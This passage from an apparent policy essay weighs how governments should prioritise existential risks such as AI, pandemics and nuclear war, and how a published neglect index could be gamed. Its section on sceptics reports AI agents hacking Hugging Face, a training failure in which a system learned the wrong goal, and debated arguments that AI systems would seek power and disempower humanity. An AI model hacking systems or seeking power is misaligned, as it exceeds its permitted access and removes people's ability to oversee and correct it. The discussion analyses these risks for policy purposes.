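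The choice of experts can also determine the answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to seek the arguments out. Safety researchers and AI engineers could both reasonably call themselves experts, but a panel of safety researchers would probably give a government quite different advice from a panel of engineers.

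The amount of research on each risk is a poor substitute for forecasts as the benchmark, because researchers' attention is uneven too. Jehn and colleagues sorted the literature into ten clusters by shared references. AI had the most documents and climate change was a close second, while nuclear war had no cluster of its own, almost the reverse of what Boyd and Wilson found at the UN. Most of the work came from the United States and Britain, and a small group of authors wrote a large part of it. In 2020 output fell or stayed flat in every cluster except pandemics, so researchers respond to focusing events much as governments do.

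Some of the contrast comes from vocabulary. People have studied nuclear war since the 1940s, mostly without using the phrases that Jehn and colleagues searched for. Boyd and Wilson's count missed UN documents on climate change for much the same reason. Each search partly measures who uses the language of existential risk.

### Probability and marginal benefit

Even with a perfect forecast, a government would need to know how much good the next dollar spent on each risk would do. Economists call this the marginal benefit.

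A simple model shows when probability alone is a good guide. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose that each doubling of the budget m removes a fixed fraction c of the original risk. The benefit of one more dollar is then proportional to c × p × H / m, so it shrinks as the budget grows. Money is in the right place when the next dollar does equal good everywhere, which happens when

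m is proportional to c × p × H

Spending in proportion to probability is therefore right only if all the risks are equally harmful and equally easy to reduce. If AI were three times as likely as a pandemic to cause a given amount of harm, but doubling the budget for each removed only a third as large a share of the AI risk as of the pandemic risk, the two should get the same amount of money.

Nobody knows c with any precision for AI, nuclear war or supervolcanoes, and it could be negative for some kinds of spending. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of faster scientific progress against the chance that new biological knowledge will help someone cause a catastrophe. It uses the tournament's forecasts as its best evidence on biological disasters, but acknowledges that specialists and superforecasters disagree widely. A grant for biology might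 lower the risk of a pandemic, raise it or do both, so a researcher who counts the whole grant as pandemic preparedness is assuming that it lowers the risk.

This makes the benchmark gap much less certain than the gap between words and deeds. The best a researcher can do is calculate the benchmark gap under several sets of assumptions. The case for more money is strong if a risk looks underfunded under all of them. If the result depends on whose forecast is used, the researcher has found that forecasters disagree about the risk, which isn't evidence of government failure.

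### Sceptics

Some critics think governments should pay little attention to certain risks, regardless of the results of a survey of worried experts. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers a more detailed challenge to one of the main arguments for taking that risk seriously.

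The argument starts from the premise that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals might seek it. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare matters too. Anyone who concludes that humanity will lose control has to show that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering everyone else.

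Defenders usually point to training failures, such as a system that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad thinks that such examples come from very simple systems and that modern language models understand human values far better. When GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also examines mathematical theorems meant to prove that AI systems will seek power, and concludes that they don't establish the strong claim either.

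The distinction between useful goals and catastrophic ones is sound and puts the burden of proof in the right place. The evidence from conversation is weaker. A model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it while working on a task. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even though models of that generation can easily explain why hacking is wrong. That incident was much less serious than an attempt to take permanent control of the world. Thorstad's argument also doesn't address other dangers, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

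A policymaker who finds Thorstad persuasive should lower their estimate of the probability of this kind of catastrophe, but only a very large reduction would justify ignoring the risk. The superforecasters were already more sceptical than the specialists, yet their 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, applied to 8 billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths, or roughly 400,000 a year. To defend spending almost nothing, a sceptic has to argue that the chance is hundreds of times smaller or that the money would achieve nothing.

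In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the field for other reasons. They call the study of global catastrophes vital, but argue that its most influential approach depends on values that few people share. Bostrom's later definition, for example, counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

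Most governments would not think of technological stagnation as a risk they are neglecting. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of the far future, and to involve the public in deciding what to prioritise. Applying this to a benchmark means stating whose values it uses and testing whether the results hold under different values. A benchmark that counts only deaths among people now alive avoids much of the dispute, though people who think future generations matter just as much will still object.

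### How institutions could game a published index

Once an index affects a government's reputation, officials have a reason to improve the score in the easiest way available, which is to say less about the risks. In the invented example, the government could cut its pandemic warnings from 50 to 12 and its AI warnings from 30 to 1. The gap would fall from 0.30 to almost nothing with no new spending.

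The index has a serious flaw, because the first minister to speak openly about a neglected risk would widen their own government's gap. A country that says little and spends little has a small gap despite its poor record. The remedy is to publish the number of warnings and the amount of money alongside the gap, and to criticise a government only if it falls short on something besides consistency.

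Officials could also relabel spending. If the government in the example persuaded the researcher that $5 million of its $80 million in deterrence spending was risk reduction, its gap would drop from 0.20 to 0.11. People outside the government should therefore classify the budget under rules they publish in advance, and apply any change in the rules to earlier years as well.

If the index rewards concrete commitments, ministries can fill their documents with deadlines for trivial tasks, such as holding a meeting or updating a web page. Language models make this easier because they can write such text in bulk, and officials could test their drafts on the same kind of model that does the scoring. To counter this, researchers could check a random sample of old commitments each year to see how many the government had completed. Britain's pandemic planners would have scored well in 2017 for the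 lessons they drew from Exercise Cygnus, but they would have scored badly on this check in 2020 because most of the work to apply those lessons was still unfinished.

Officials could also influence the benchmark. A government that prefers to spend nothing on AI could appoint a panel of experts who consider the risk negligible, and a ministry that wants a larger budget could appoint experts who consider it serious. Publishing the results under several benchmarks makes this harder, since officials would have to influence all of them. But it also lets every institution defend itself by quoting the benchmark that suits it, so the researcher should say in advance which result would count as neglect.
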